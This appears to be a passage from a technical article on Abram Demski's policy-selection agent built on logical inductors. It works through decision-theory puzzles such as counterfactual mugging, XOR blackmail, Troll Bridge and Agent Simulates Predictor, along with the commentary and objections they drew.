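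In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski describes his sequel, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treat self-modifying acts as a separate class whose effects are certain. In the sequel, every act has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at MATS, a research training programme, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory. He is studying when agents that do update should trust one another, using one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI.

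## A two-stage agent built from a logical inductor

A selection stage needs probabilities for facts it hasn't had time to calculate. Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, gets them from a logical inductor, the market in mathematical statements that Garrabrant and colleagues devised. His agent runs the inductor for f(*n*) steps and uses the prices to choose a program. It then continues running the inductor to *n* steps and gives the new prices to the program, which chooses an action.

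The function f has to grow much more slowly than *n*. Demski's example is f(*n*) = log(*n*). With base-2 logarithms, an agent whose inductor runs for about a million steps would choose its program after 20 steps.

### The algorithm

The agent faces a numbered series of decision problems. In problem *n* it takes an action A(*n*) and gets a utility U(*n*), which is all it cares about. It doesn't try to maximise a total over the series. Let P_*n* be the inductor's prices after *n* steps, and let Π_*n* be the set of candidate programs, each of which takes P_*n* as its input and returns an action. Writing *m* for f(*n*), the agent computes

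best_*n* = argmax_{*p* ∈ Π_*n*} E_*m*(U(*x*) | f(*x*) = *m* and policy(*x*) = *p*),

policy_*n* = a random member of Π_*n* if explore_*n* is true, and best_*n* otherwise,

A(*n*) = policy_*n*(P_*n*).

In the first line, E_*m* is an expected value computed from the prices after *m* steps. For each program *p*, the agent estimates its utility given that it chose *p*, and "argmax" picks the program with the highest estimate. The second line makes the agent occasionally try a random program. The third line runs the chosen program on the later prices and returns the result as the agent's action.

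The estimate concerns an unknown problem *x*, whichever one gives the selection stage *m* steps, because statements that mention *n* itself may be too long to be traded in the early market. If f is the base-2 logarithm, for example, a selection stage of 1,000 steps belongs to a problem whose number has about 1,000 binary digits, while the number 1,000 has only ten. Leaving *n* unspecified should do little harm, because the chosen program runs later and can use the market's beliefs about the real *n*. Demski also assumes a stronger inductor than usual, one that even traders with exponential running time can't exploit, so that it has good early beliefs about the statements the agent does need.

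The agent compares programs by conditioning on its choice, as in evidential decision theory. Garrabrant had left open which decision theory the selection stage should use, and Demski argues that conditioning is the only method an agent will ever have. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and see how each does. The agent inside can't, because it only has the situation as it is. But if it reasons from an earlier point, before it has worked out what it will do, conditioning on different programs gives much the same comparison. The comparison varies slightly with the amount of computing power used, and no version stands out as the correct one.

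Christiano commented that policy selection seemed very close to Dai's UDT2. Demski replied that policy selection has a precise definition, which UDT2 lacks, and that f controls how updateless the agent is. He didn't expect it to solve any problem that UDT2 would get wrong. A UDT2 agent also decides how long to think, whereas policy selection fixes the time in advance. Demski later played down this difference, because the policy-selection agent can choose a program that waits, thinks for longer and chooses again.

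A program could also ignore the later prices and compute its own beliefs from scratch, which would make the algorithm little different from "son of X". Demski answers that the useful programs tend to be short and to leave most of the computation to the inductor. One of them picks the action with the highest expected utility under the later prices. Another, for the prisoner's dilemma, looks up how likely the other player is to cooperate. Demski would like the good programs to have a structure that people can understand, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this.

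An earlier LessWrong post, *Predictable Exploration* (2017), gives another reason to keep the programs simple. The market can't reason properly about every possible function from prices to actions, especially early on. The post therefore suggests programs that depend on a few key beliefs, but it gives no rule for choosing them.

### Trying out programs

The agent needs experience running each program to estimate its value in the selection stage. An agent that never runs a program can hold any belief about it, and its estimates are poor for programs it rarely runs. The agent calculates an expected value conditional on an event by dividing by the event's probability. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) points out that this magnifies small errors. If the event has a probability of 1%, an error of 0.001 in the numerator becomes an error of 0.1.

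Demski makes explore_*n* pseudorandom, which means that a fixed calculation determines it but the early market can't predict it. The usual method uses a statement about its own price, such as "after *m* steps, my price is below 1 cent". Traders push the price to about a cent, and the market can't predict the statement much better than by treating it as true 1% of the time. The agent explores whenever the statement is true.

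Exploring over programs at an early stage also fixes a fault in agents that explore over single actions. Garrabrant describes an agent that chooses between 5 and 10 points, and gets a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take 5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so neither can tell when the agent is about to explore.

Suppose the reward is 100 points times the predicted probability of taking 5. An agent that takes 5 in 99% of rounds gets a reward of 99 points every round. It scores 104 when it takes 5 and 109 when it experiments with 10, so it learns to take 10. The predicted probability of taking 5 then falls and the reward drops to about 1 point, but taking 5 as an experiment doesn't raise it again. The agent ends up with about 11 points a round instead of the 105 it could have had.

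In policy selection, exploration is unpredictable only to the early market. A predictor with *n* steps can rerun the selection stage, see that the agent is trying the program "take 5", and give the agent the full reward. The agent learns that this program earns 105 points and that "take 10" earns 10.

If the agent explored over single actions in a predictable way, it would do badly in a prisoner's dilemma, because the other player would see when it was about to cooperate and take advantage. A program can instead make cooperation depend on a prediction of what the other player will do. NicerBot cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the chance that the other player will cooperate (for example, 71% if the estimate is 70%). This rewards the other player for cooperating more often, and two NicerBots push each other towards full cooperation.

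Demski calls this outcome between two policy-selection agents plausible, but not proven. NicerBot isn't the best response to itself, because each player would gain by cooperating slightly less often than the other. *Predictable Exploration* warns that a cunning opponent might also defect against NicerBot until the agent tried a more generous program. The outcome could change a great deal if the two agents used different functions f.

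The set of candidate programs has to grow with *n*, or it might never include the best one. But it can't grow too quickly, because the estimates for new programs are inaccurate at first and the agent picks the program with the highest estimate. Suppose a thousand programs are all worth 10 points and the estimates are wrong by up to 5 points in either direction. The agent will probably pick a program whose estimate is almost 15.

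The market can correct this if the mistake is regular enough. Suppose the winning program is always worth δ less than its estimate. A trader can't single out that program, because a trader's orders have to vary continuously with the prices. But the trader can bet against every program whose estimate is within ε of the highest, which is profitable if ε is smaller than δ. If the set of programs is too large, the trader won't have time to find all of these, so Demski wants the set to grow slowly enough that the trader can find them while ε shrinks towards zero. He doesn't calculate the required growth rate, but he thinks it quite likely that one exists.

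### How the agent comes to pay

Suppose that problem *n* is a counterfactual mugging whose coin is a digit of pi that takes more than f(*n*) steps to calculate but fewer than *n*. After f(*n*) steps, a good inductor's price for "the digit is odd" is about 50 cents. The agent therefore expects the usual $4,950 from a program that pays and nothing from one that refuses, so it chooses the one that pays. That program still pays at step *n*, when the inductor's prices show that the digit is even.

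The selection stage can learn these values from problems with smaller numbers, whose digits it has had time to calculate. In some of those problems, simpler versions of the agent paid or refused as an experiment. A reader of *Musings on Exploration* explains how this lets an agent learn about a problem it will face only once. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 in the same situation and see what happens to it.

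Demski argues informally that policy selection converges to paying as long as the coin is too hard for the market at time f(*n*). This means that in a series of muggings with suitably hard coins, there is some number *N* beyond which the agent always chooses to pay, except when it explores. His argument does not establish how large *N* is.

So there is no guarantee for any particular *n*, even one as large as a trillion. The inductor's early price for "the digit is odd" might be half a cent, and paying would then seem to lose $49.50 on average.

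A slow-growing f makes the wait longer. If the inductor needs 100 steps before its prices are sensible, an agent that uses the base-2 logarithm as f needs 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, in its execution stage.

The coins also have to get harder to predict as *n* grows. If the coin is a fixed digit, such as the 10,000th, f(*n*) eventually becomes large enough for the selection stage to calculate that digit. The 10,000th digit is 8, which means paying would lose $100, so the selection stage then chooses a program that refuses. A slower-growing f postpones this, but it also makes the selection stage choose using cruder beliefs.

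Stuart Armstrong asked in the comments whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide then how to handle them. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough for the agent to recognise a mugging. Armstrong also suggested that the agent could commit to ignoring the coin. Demski thought that this would work as a special rule, but that information doesn't always divide neatly into things to ignore and things to update on. In policy selection, the agent instead chooses how its action should depend on what it learns, and ignoring the coin is one option.

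### Two fives, a blackmailer and some flowers

The 5-and-10 problem offers the agent 5 or 10 units of utility, with no predictor, to test whether it can get an obvious choice right. Without exploration, a logical inductor agent can fail because Garrabrant's rich trader bets that taking 10 would be a disaster, and those bets are never tested. In policy selection, exploration sometimes makes the agent run the program "take 10". The trader then loses its bets, and the agent eventually learns to take 10.

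XOR blackmail tests whether the agent can refuse a demand that seems worth meeting. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the agent $2 million. A researcher who can predict both the disaster and the agent's behavior sends the agent a letter asking for $1 million if either the disaster is going to happen or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both ("XOR" means this exclusive "or"). The agent knows this rule.

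| Policy | Disaster (1%) | No disaster (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, lose $2 million | Letter, lose $1 million | $1,010,000 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, lose $2 million | No letter, lose nothing | $20,000 |

Paying does not prevent the disaster, which has a 1% chance of happening under either policy. It only changes the cases in which the letter arrives. An agent that has already received the letter may nevertheless reason that the disaster will happen if it refuses but not if it pays, so that paying seems to save $1 million.

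Demski has to set this up carefully because the agent receives the letter as an extra entry in the later inductor's list of theorems. To find out how the agent would respond, the researcher runs a simulated copy whose list always includes the letter. The selection stage chooses before either list has any effect. It compares the two expected losses in the table and comes to choose a program that refuses.

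In the flower problem, someone builds an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary utility function. The builder inspects the agent's code and switches it on only if it will predictably plant them. Suppose existing is worth 10 to the agent and planting reduces that by 1. A policy of planting is then worth 9, and a policy of not planting is worth 0 because the builder would never run an agent that followed it. Once the agent knows it exists, however, not planting is worth 10, while planting is still worth 9.

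If the selection stage hasn't worked out whether the agent exists, it chooses to plant. Demski points out that whether this is possible depends on how the problem is formalized. The utility function has to cover the worlds in which the builder never runs the agent, and the inductor must not start with information that reveals whether the agent exists. Including axioms about the agent or a record of its observations would be natural, but the agent could then infer from these that it exists before it chose a program, and it would no longer have a reason to plant.

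### Troll Bridge

Policy selection probably fails Troll Bridge, a problem that is mainly Sam Eisenstat's work. An agent can stay and get 5, or cross a bridge to get 10. If the agent crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. In symbols, U(*n*) is 5 if the agent stays, 0 if it crosses while explore_*n* is true, and 10 if it crosses otherwise.

An agent that starts out believing the bridge is dangerous will never learn otherwise, because it crosses only when it explores, and the bridge blows up every time it does. Demski argues that the agent will eventually refuse to cross even if it starts out with the right belief, which would mean that a bad starting belief is not the only cause.

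The argument uses Löb's theorem. If a system such as Peano arithmetic can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", then by this theorem it can also prove X. Here, X is the claim that if the agent crosses in problem *n*, it gets 0.

1. Suppose that the inductor has a proof of X by step f(*n*).
2. The selection stage then expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying. If *n* is large enough for its prices to be nearly consistent with the proof, it chooses a program that stays.
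3. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, which is what X claims.
5. So if X has a proof, X is true. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it can prove this too.
6. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove X.
7. Once the selection stage has this proof, it chooses to stay, and the agent crosses only when it explores.

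The agent might cross safely for a very long time, getting 10 in almost every problem, and then stop when it finds the proof. If it could disregard the proof, it could keep crossing, because the bridge is dangerous only once the agent is convinced that it is.

A slower-growing f doesn't help, because a single proof of X covers every sufficiently large *n*, and the selection stage will eventually find that proof if f keeps growing. If the proof takes a million steps to find, using the base-2 logarithm only delays its discovery until *n* is 2^1,000,000. In the mugging, by contrast, the coin can get harder to determine as *n* grows, so the selection stage can remain unable to determine it. If f stopped growing, the selection stage might never find the proof of X, but it would also never get any better at choosing programs.

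Demski warned that he hadn't checked the argument in detail, though he was fairly sure of its conclusion. Christiano didn't believe it. He thought the argument needed great care with Löb's theorem and with what counts as "sufficiently large". He suggested checking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money traded to make the agent cross. That trader might keep the price of a safe crossing high even after a proof of X appeared, in which case step 2 would fail.

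Demski answered that it depends on how the inductor treats proofs. If the price of a statement jumps to $1 as soon as someone proves it, a proof of X would immediately wipe out the wealthy trader. He expected a standard inductor, whose prices merely move quickly towards $1, to behave similarly, but agreed that this needed checking.

*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018), a follow-up to this exchange, concludes that an inductor whose prices jump probably does fail. A standard inductor also seems able to fail, because of an oversight in its limit on traders' spending, which covers only money they might lose. Someone who buys shares in a proven statement can't lose, so even a poor trader can buy enough of them to overwhelm a rich one.

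The post then describes a modified inductor that limits how many shares each trader can buy. In its version of the problem, the agent gets 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying and 0 for being blown up. A wealthy "enforcer" starts buying shares in a safe crossing when they cost less than 51 cents, and it will spend everything it has to stop the price from falling below 50.5 cents. The agent then always values crossing at slightly more than 0.5, so it crosses. Any trader who wants to push the price down has to sell shares to the enforcer for about 51 cents each, and those shares nearly always turn out to be worth $1.

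This seems to get the agent across, but the post assumes without proof that the enforcer's opponents, who lose money on average, will almost never become as rich as the enforcer if it starts with enough money. The argument also depends on news of safe crossings arriving at least as fast as news of explosions. The modified market isn't strictly a logical inductor, because some fast traders can exploit it, although the post claims that it keeps all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved. The approach works only if the market includes the enforcer from the start.

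*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) raises a more general objection to escaping the proof by treating logic loosely. It points out that an inductor that responds more fully to proofs has better beliefs, since it leaves less free money for other traders. It seems wrong that better beliefs should make an agent stop crossing a safe bridge. The post instead proposes letting the agent's estimate of what would happen if it crossed differ from its expectation conditional on crossing. The agent could then accept the proof and still think it worth crossing. The details remain to be worked out, and the post says that none of its proposals deals with counterfactual mugging, for which logical updatelessness still seems the best hope.

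One could also dismiss Troll Bridge as an unfair test. The troll responds to why the agent crosses, which violates Demski and colleagues' assumption that success depends only on how an agent behaves. *Musings on Exploration* argues that a similar troll could defeat almost any method of learning by experiment. Even a person might never learn to cross if the bridge blew up whenever they thought, "I feel like doing something unusual and seeing what happens."

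This is a good reply when the agent starts with a low opinion of the bridge, but it is less convincing against the proof. A learner that doesn't reason about proofs can keep crossing forever if it starts with enough confidence, because its good experiences keep confirming that confidence. Under the Löbian argument, if the agent gives proofs the weight that step 2 requires, no starting belief is enough to keep it crossing.

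Exploration can also be dangerous without a troll. An agent that keeps trying every action will eventually do something disastrous if one of the actions is irreversible. *Musings on Exploration* predicts that agents will remove their exploration steps for this reason, and favours experimenting only when the information seems worth the risk. A reader replied that an agent would keep exploring if it recognised that it needed to. Policy selection has no safeguard against this danger. The programs it tries at random can take any action available to the agent, and they can use the results of the much longer computation.

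### A choice the agent can't revisit

Demski also considers an agent that has to act several times within one problem. It chooses a single program in advance and uses it for every action:

A(*n*, *i*) = policy_*n*(O_*n*,*i*),

where O_*n*,*i* is what the agent has observed by its *i*th action, including the inductor's latest prices. He thinks it likely that one could prove such a program wouldn't want to replace itself with another that runs about as fast. It could ask the inductor what the other program would do and then do that. He leaves aside replacements that merely run faster, and cases in which Omega pays agents to modify themselves.

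Even a proof of this wouldn't satisfy Demski, because the agent's program is fixed. The program may be able to detect that another would do better and copy it, but nothing guarantees this. He would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to follow and still be reflectively consistent, and he doubts that policy selection will lead to one.

He calls the method a "dirty trick" that provides no insight and depends on a careful choice of f. He thought it was still worth describing because it solved more problems at once than any other trick he knew of. People had been interested in these problems partly because they hoped a solution would explain what it means to be updateless about mathematics. Policy selection gets the right answers by making the agent choose before it knows too much, but it doesn't explain how much the agent should know when it chooses.

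By 2019 Demski had come to think that updateless decision theory might be wrong in spirit, not just incomplete. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, so if an agent isn't supposed to update, it is hard to specify when it should think. The agent can avoid a hasty choice by deciding to wait, but only if its early beliefs are good enough for it to recognize how bad they are, which logical induction doesn't guarantee.

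His main worry was what happens when several such agents meet. An updateless agent has an advantage over agents that update. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. An updateless driver can commit to going straight, and an opponent who knows this and reacts sensibly will swerve. But if both drivers are updateless, each wants to commit first, so each has a reason to decide earlier and with less information. They also have less time to choose a whole policy, which is harder to choose than a single action.

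A single agent's later selves can coordinate because they all go back to the same early beliefs, whereas two separate agents have no reason to share such beliefs. Experience could teach them what to expect from each other, but agents that choose a policy early lack most of that experience when they choose.

One reader objected that no decision theory could solve this, since the best way to play against others always depends on who they are. Demski agreed that no strategy works against everyone. But he said that a theory for a single agent can at least define what is best given that agent's uncertainty, and that he wanted something equally satisfying for games.

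He still thought agents should be updateless about ordinary coins. This no longer seemed right to him for mathematical facts, but he was uncomfortable treating the two so differently. He suggested that an agent might learn from experience when to act as if it hadn't updated, instead of relying on a fixed set of early beliefs. He didn't know whether this would help agents coordinate with one another.

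## Who can simulate whom: the computing power of agent and predictor

A policy-selection agent limits how much it computes before it chooses a program. How well this works also depends on how much the predictor can compute, because each may be able to simulate the other.

If the predictor runs the agent's code, its prediction depends on the agent's policy, which gives the agent a reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem or to pay Omega. An agent loses this reason if it learns the prediction by running the predictor's code and treats everything it has calculated as settled. A two-stage agent selects a program before running it, so nothing the program calculates can change that choice, even if the program simulates the predictor.

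### Agent Simulates Predictor

In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power makes the agent poorer. Vladimir Slepnev published it in 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*, and it became known as Agent Simulates Predictor. Drescher had derived it from prisoner's dilemmas that Dai and others were discussing, in which the player with more time works out the other's move and defects.

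As usual, the transparent box contains $1,000 and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's decision theory and computing power, and makes its prediction from these without running the agent step by step. The agent uses UDT and can run the predictor step by step.

1. While working out what would follow from each choice, the agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full.
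2. The prediction now has a probability of 1, and it keeps that probability whichever choice the agent supposes it makes.
3. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the prediction was.
4. The predictor can follow this reasoning without running the agent. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. If it had predictably taken one box, it would have got $1,000,000.

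An agent that can run the predictor is in much the same position as one facing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. UDT takes one box in the transparent version even when it can see the million, because it doesn't condition on what it sees. But an agent that runs the predictor learns the contents from its own calculations, which UDT does take into account.

The predictor reaches its answer by reasoning about the agent, so it would have filled the box for an agent that predictably ignored its own simulation of the predictor. This counts against one critic's argument that the problem stipulates a predictor that expects two-boxing regardless of what the agent is like.

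It also seems that the agent could decide not to run the predictor, as a sensible person might. The versions of UDT formalised by then didn't allow this, because they didn't include the option to stop thinking. An agent following a better theory should stop without needing a special rule for this problem.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a version with proofs, in which the strength of each side's axioms matters as well as its computing power. In the case where the agent does well, the predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic for one that shows what the agent does. The agent searches only proofs up to a certain length in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. It looks for a proof that some action earns $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the first action for which it finds one. ZFC can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves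 is true, so the agent has a short proof that the predictor will fill the box if and only if the agent takes one box. It therefore takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

If the agent and predictor swap methods, the agent does badly. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length, and the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. The agent can follow the predictor's whole search, so it can prove what is in the box. It then proves that taking both boxes earns $1,001,000 if the box is full and $1,000 if it is empty, and it takes both in either case. The predictor finds a short proof of this, so it leaves the box empty.

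One could defend this agent by pointing out that its axioms don't imply that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A reader of Slepnev's post thought this gave the predictor an unfair advantage. Giving the agent a matching axiom wouldn't fix this, because two systems that each prove the other consistent are both inconsistent.

Dai created his two Newcomb variants using Drescher's trick of turning a game between agents into a problem for a single agent. He thought that UDT failed the variant with a limit of 10^100 steps for the same reason it failed Drescher's problem, which was that it spent too long thinking, but he wasn't sure whether the two problems were similar in any deeper way. They differ in at least one respect, since Drescher's agent loses because of what it learns, while Dai's would lose by taking too long even if it learned nothing.

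In the variant with a million boxes, Omega puts money in every box except the one it expects the agent to choose. Omega can compute for 10^100 steps, and the agent for only 10^50 steps more. The agent gets nothing if Omega can predict its choice, but gets $999,999 on average if its choice is as good as random to Omega.

### How policy selection gets the million

Demski simplifies Drescher's problem by restating it for logical inductors. An inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger axioms, so only computing power matters. The predictor runs its inductor for fewer steps than the agent uses in its execution stage, but for many more than the agent uses in its selection stage.

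The agent can tell exactly what the predictor will do from its late prices, but not from its early ones. During the selection stage, the program "take one box" therefore looks worth about $1,000,000 and "take both" about $1,000. The agent chooses "take one box" and runs it in the execution stage, even though it then has time to discover that taking the other $1,000 as well would lose it nothing. The predictor can't reproduce this long computation, but it only has to reproduce the short one that chose the program and see what that program does.

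The best program depends on how the predictor uses its estimate. Suppose it fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take only that box. The agent should do so with a probability just above 95%, which earns it about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in $10,000 for each percentage point of confidence, the agent should always take one box, because taking both boxes 1% of the time costs it $10,000 and earns only $10.

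As with Demski's other results, this holds only in the long run. If the agent settles into taking one box, the predictor eventually predicts this every time.

Policy selection doesn't automatically do well in Dai's variants. Taken literally, Demski's algorithm runs the inductor for all *n* steps before the chosen program acts. If *n* is 10^200, an Omega that simulates the agent for 10^100 steps sees no answer, even though the agent chose "take one box" very early. UDT2 can avoid this because it also chooses when to stop thinking. In the game with a million boxes, the choice of box should be left to a long calculation after the selection stage, because Omega could predict any box the agent picked early.

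### Is the problem fair?

Yudkowsky and Soares consider Newcomb's problem fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it decides. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2018) questions whether Drescher's problem meets this standard, because the predictor may mispredict agents whose algorithms are too complex for it.

Dai replied that a problem is fair if it captures something about the real world, and that this one captures part of what happens in bargaining. Suppose two players each write down a sum of money and receive that sum, unless the total is more than $10, in which case both get nothing. A person facing a superintelligence can demand $9. If the superintelligence simulates the person and treats that demand as fixed, its best response is to ask for $1. If it had predictably chosen to demand $5 whatever its simulation showed, the person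 would have had no reason to ask for more than $5.

The post's author suspected that an agent could do well on such problems only by doing worse on others. Dai answered that if one decision theory did well on these problems and another on the rest, an agent could first identify the problem and then use the right theory. This assumes that the agent can identify the problem before calculating too much, which a selection stage must also do.

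Another reply is to consider a long series of rounds in which the predictor is a logical inductor that knows the results of all earlier rounds. The predictor learns how the agent behaves regardless of the agent's source code, so only the policy matters. This makes Demski's version look fair, but it doesn't help with Drescher's original, where the agent plays only once.

### Four budgets in the mugging

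In Drescher's problem, the agent has to choose before it can calculate the prediction. When Omega uses a digit of pi, the agent also has to choose before it can calculate the digit. Four numbers of steps therefore matter. The selection stage gets f(*n*) and the execution stage gets *n*, as before. Let *g* be the number of steps Omega spends on its forecast and *c* the number it takes to calculate the digit. The mugging works as intended if

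f(*n*) < *g* < *c* ≤ *n*.

Because f(*n*) is smaller than *c*, the agent's selection stage still gives each parity a probability of about 0.5, so the agent chooses to pay. Omega can rerun the selection stage, because *g* is larger than f(*n*), and so know what the agent chooses. The gap also makes it harder for the selection stage to run Omega. If the agent worked out Omega's forecast before choosing, it would treat the forecast as settled, and paying would then cost it $50 on average, whatever the forecast.

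Because *g* is smaller than *c*, Omega never has to suppose that a false arithmetic statement is true. *c* is also no larger than *n*, so the agent can confirm before it pays that it has lost.

The step counts in this table are invented. The top row satisfies all the inequalities, and each of the others breaks at least one.

| Selection f(*n*) | Forecast *g* | Digit *c* | Execution *n* | What happens if the digit is even |
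|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion | The agent pays, as Omega forecast |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 1 billion | 1 trillion | The agent calculates the digit first and chooses to refuse |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 1 billion | 1 trillion | The agent can calculate the forecast first, and then refuses |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 1 billion | 1 trillion | The result depends on how Omega makes its forecast |
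| 1 million | 10 million | 1 billion | 100 million | The agent pays without being able to check the digit |

When the forecast is limited to 100,000 steps, Drescher's problem reappears inside the selection stage. Omega can't rerun that stage, but it may still work out from the agent's design that the agent will refuse. If it does, the agent gets nothing on heads.

When the forecast gets 10 billion steps, Omega could know that the digit is odd when it predicts what the agent would do on tails. This does no harm if Omega reruns the selection stage and tells the chosen program that the digit is even, because the program "pay if Omega asks" will pay without checking. But if Omega looks for a proof that "if the digit is even, the agent pays", it will find one for every agent, because anything follows from a false statement. Omega then rewards refusers too, so refusing is worth $5,000 and paying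 is worth $4,950.

In the bottom row nothing goes wrong, but the agent doesn't need two stages. An agent using UDT 1.1 with 100 million steps would also pay, because it couldn't compute the digit in that many steps.

Even when all the inequalities hold, Omega needs enough steps left over to work out what the chosen program does. Suppose the program spends 100 billion steps looking for a loophole in the offer and pays only if it finds none. An Omega with ten million steps can learn that the agent chose this program without learning whether it will pay. So an agent that wants Omega's reward has reason to choose a simple program.

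### An agent that can't tell how hard the coin is

A reader of Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) tried a similar arrangement with proofs in place of steps. The agent uses short proofs, Omega uses medium ones long enough to simulate the agent, and only a long proof can show how the coin landed. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if there is a medium proof that "if the coin landed tails, the agent pays". The agent looks for short proofs of what each choice would earn on tails and on heads, and makes the choice with the highest total.

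The payoffs from paying add up to $9,900. Refusing could beat this only if Omega rewarded a refuser, which would require a medium proof that the agent pays on tails. But if the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses. Together, the two proofs would show that the coin didn't land tails. By assumption, no medium proof can show that, so the agent pays.

The reader then objected that the agent, unlike us, doesn't know that the coin is hard. As far as it can prove, there might be a medium proof that the coin landed heads, in which case Omega would reward everyone. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove at least that no medium proof leads to a contradiction. Short proofs can't establish that, so the agent can't work out what would happen if it refused, and this is the only reason it pays.

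Demski replied that a logical inductor doesn't need a proof that a coin is hard. It can guess this from experience or from the assumptions that cryptographers rely on. If it can't, it is right to give some probability to Omega being able to work out the coin. With the usual stakes, if the agent gives probability *h* to the coin being easy enough for Omega to reward everyone on heads, refusing is worth $5,000 × *h*, so paying is better as long as *h* is below 0.99. The reader granted that Demski might be right, and said that the agent could then spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a successor.

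### Asking why Omega chose this question

An agent that runs Omega's code learns the forecast or the digit. It could instead model how Omega chose which digit to ask about. Another reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* proposed that the agent should decide whether to pay this way, using its real uncertainty about Omega rather than trying to recover an earlier state in which it hadn't done the mathematics.

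This can change the answer. Suppose Omega asks for $10 because the first digit of 2^2^2^2^2 is even, and says that it would have given you $9 if the digit had been odd and you were the kind of person who pays. You know that the number starts with a 2. At even odds the bet loses 50 cents on average, so you should refuse. If Omega instead picked a huge power without checking its first digit, it had a 60.9% chance of getting an odd one, by Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit turns up in numbers of widely varying size. Paying is then worth 0.609 × $9 − 0.391 × $10, or about $1.57 on average.

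The reader didn't know exactly what the agent should forget when it models Omega, or how far back the model should go. Demski objected that the agent should use its own prior, because it would then have no reason to replace itself. Demski asked why the agent should give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in an extremely unlikely world just because Omega thought that world was likely.

Demski then partly took this back. If Omega imagines a version of you that finds the other world likely, that version controls whether you get the million, and from its point of view, you control whether it does. Paying is then like cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with an altered copy of yourself. Demski still wouldn't pay if, under the agent's own prior, Omega was very likely to ask for money and very unlikely to give any.

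The reader also conceded that you probably shouldn't pay an Omega that offers a reward if the second prime number is 4, and certainly shouldn't pay one that searches for complicated false statements, even if you were unsure about those statements beforehand. Demski added that paying might still be part of a good policy if Omega reached such absurd statements by a process equally likely to pick true ones.

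In Nesov's version, Omega's decision to run the game doesn't depend on the digit, so considering why Omega chose that digit also leads to even odds. Omega's reason for choosing the digit matters more when Omega might be cheating. If Omega always looks for even digits, a selection stage that hasn't calculated the digit would choose to pay, unless it also considered how Omega finds its digits.

### Who gets the money

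*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes the two problems by which self benefits from choosing early. In Agent Simulates Predictor, choosing early earns more for the agent in the situation it is actually in, and Demski calls such cases "all-upside". He calls cases like counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside", because the gain goes to another possible self that the agent no longer believes in when it decides. Whether that gain justifies the loss depends entirely on the prior.

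In Drescher's problem, if the predictor is accurate, everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and everyone who takes both gets $1,000. In the mugging, when the coin lands tails, people who refuse to pay end up $100 richer than people who pay. Someone who thinks you should keep your $100 can therefore still want an agent to have a selection stage, because it makes the agent richer in Drescher's problem without requiring it to care about a world it has ruled out.

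One reader objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both cases. Suppose the agent has run the predictor and found that the opaque box is empty. If it takes only that box, it gets nothing, and the $1,000,000 goes to an agent that found the box full. According to the reader, the cases differ because the agent can make the empty box impossible by taking only that box, since an accurate predictor would then have filled it, whereas hearing "tails" remains possible whether the agent pays or refuses.

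Demski agreed and said that a commitment rules out some worlds in favour of better ones in an all-upside case, but is a gamble in a mixed-upside case. He added that it is unclear what the "real prior" is for mathematical facts, so a choice that is good whatever the probabilities is much more objectively justified.

A case can involve a coin without being mixed-upside. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which *Applying the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma to Logical Uncertainty* (2020) applies to digits of pi, an agent that always pays ends up $9,900 richer whichever way the coin lands.

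Agent Simulates Predictor is therefore the better argument for choosing before calculating everything, but it doesn't show that the agent has to do this by policy selection. Demski names an earlier proposal, asymptotic decision theory, that handles all-upside cases and doesn't pay in the mugging. In his account of policy selection, he says this proposal got games between agents horribly wrong. He thinks a natural theory is unlikely to handle the mixed-upside cases without also handling the all-upside ones, and policy selection handles both to a limited extent. He suggests that an agent might do better with two mechanisms, one with strong guarantees for the all-upside cases and a messier one with weaker guarantees for the rest.

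Another reader thought this distinction was a waste of time. An agent that maximizes ordinary expected utility would accept an offer today to become one that will pay in a mugging tomorrow. An AI therefore won't long keep a theory that refuses to pay, so the reader saw no reason to study one. But this argument, like the one for letting a causal refuser rewrite itself, covers only future muggings. Demski answered that it might be impossible to combine full updatelessness with logical induction. An agent would then have to become reflectively consistent in some other way, or people would have to give up on reflective consistency and find another way to get what they wanted from it.

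In a later comment, Demski said he still thought in terms of the two types, but that splitting the problem this way hadn't yet helped him solve either part.

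## How much less computation the selection stage should get

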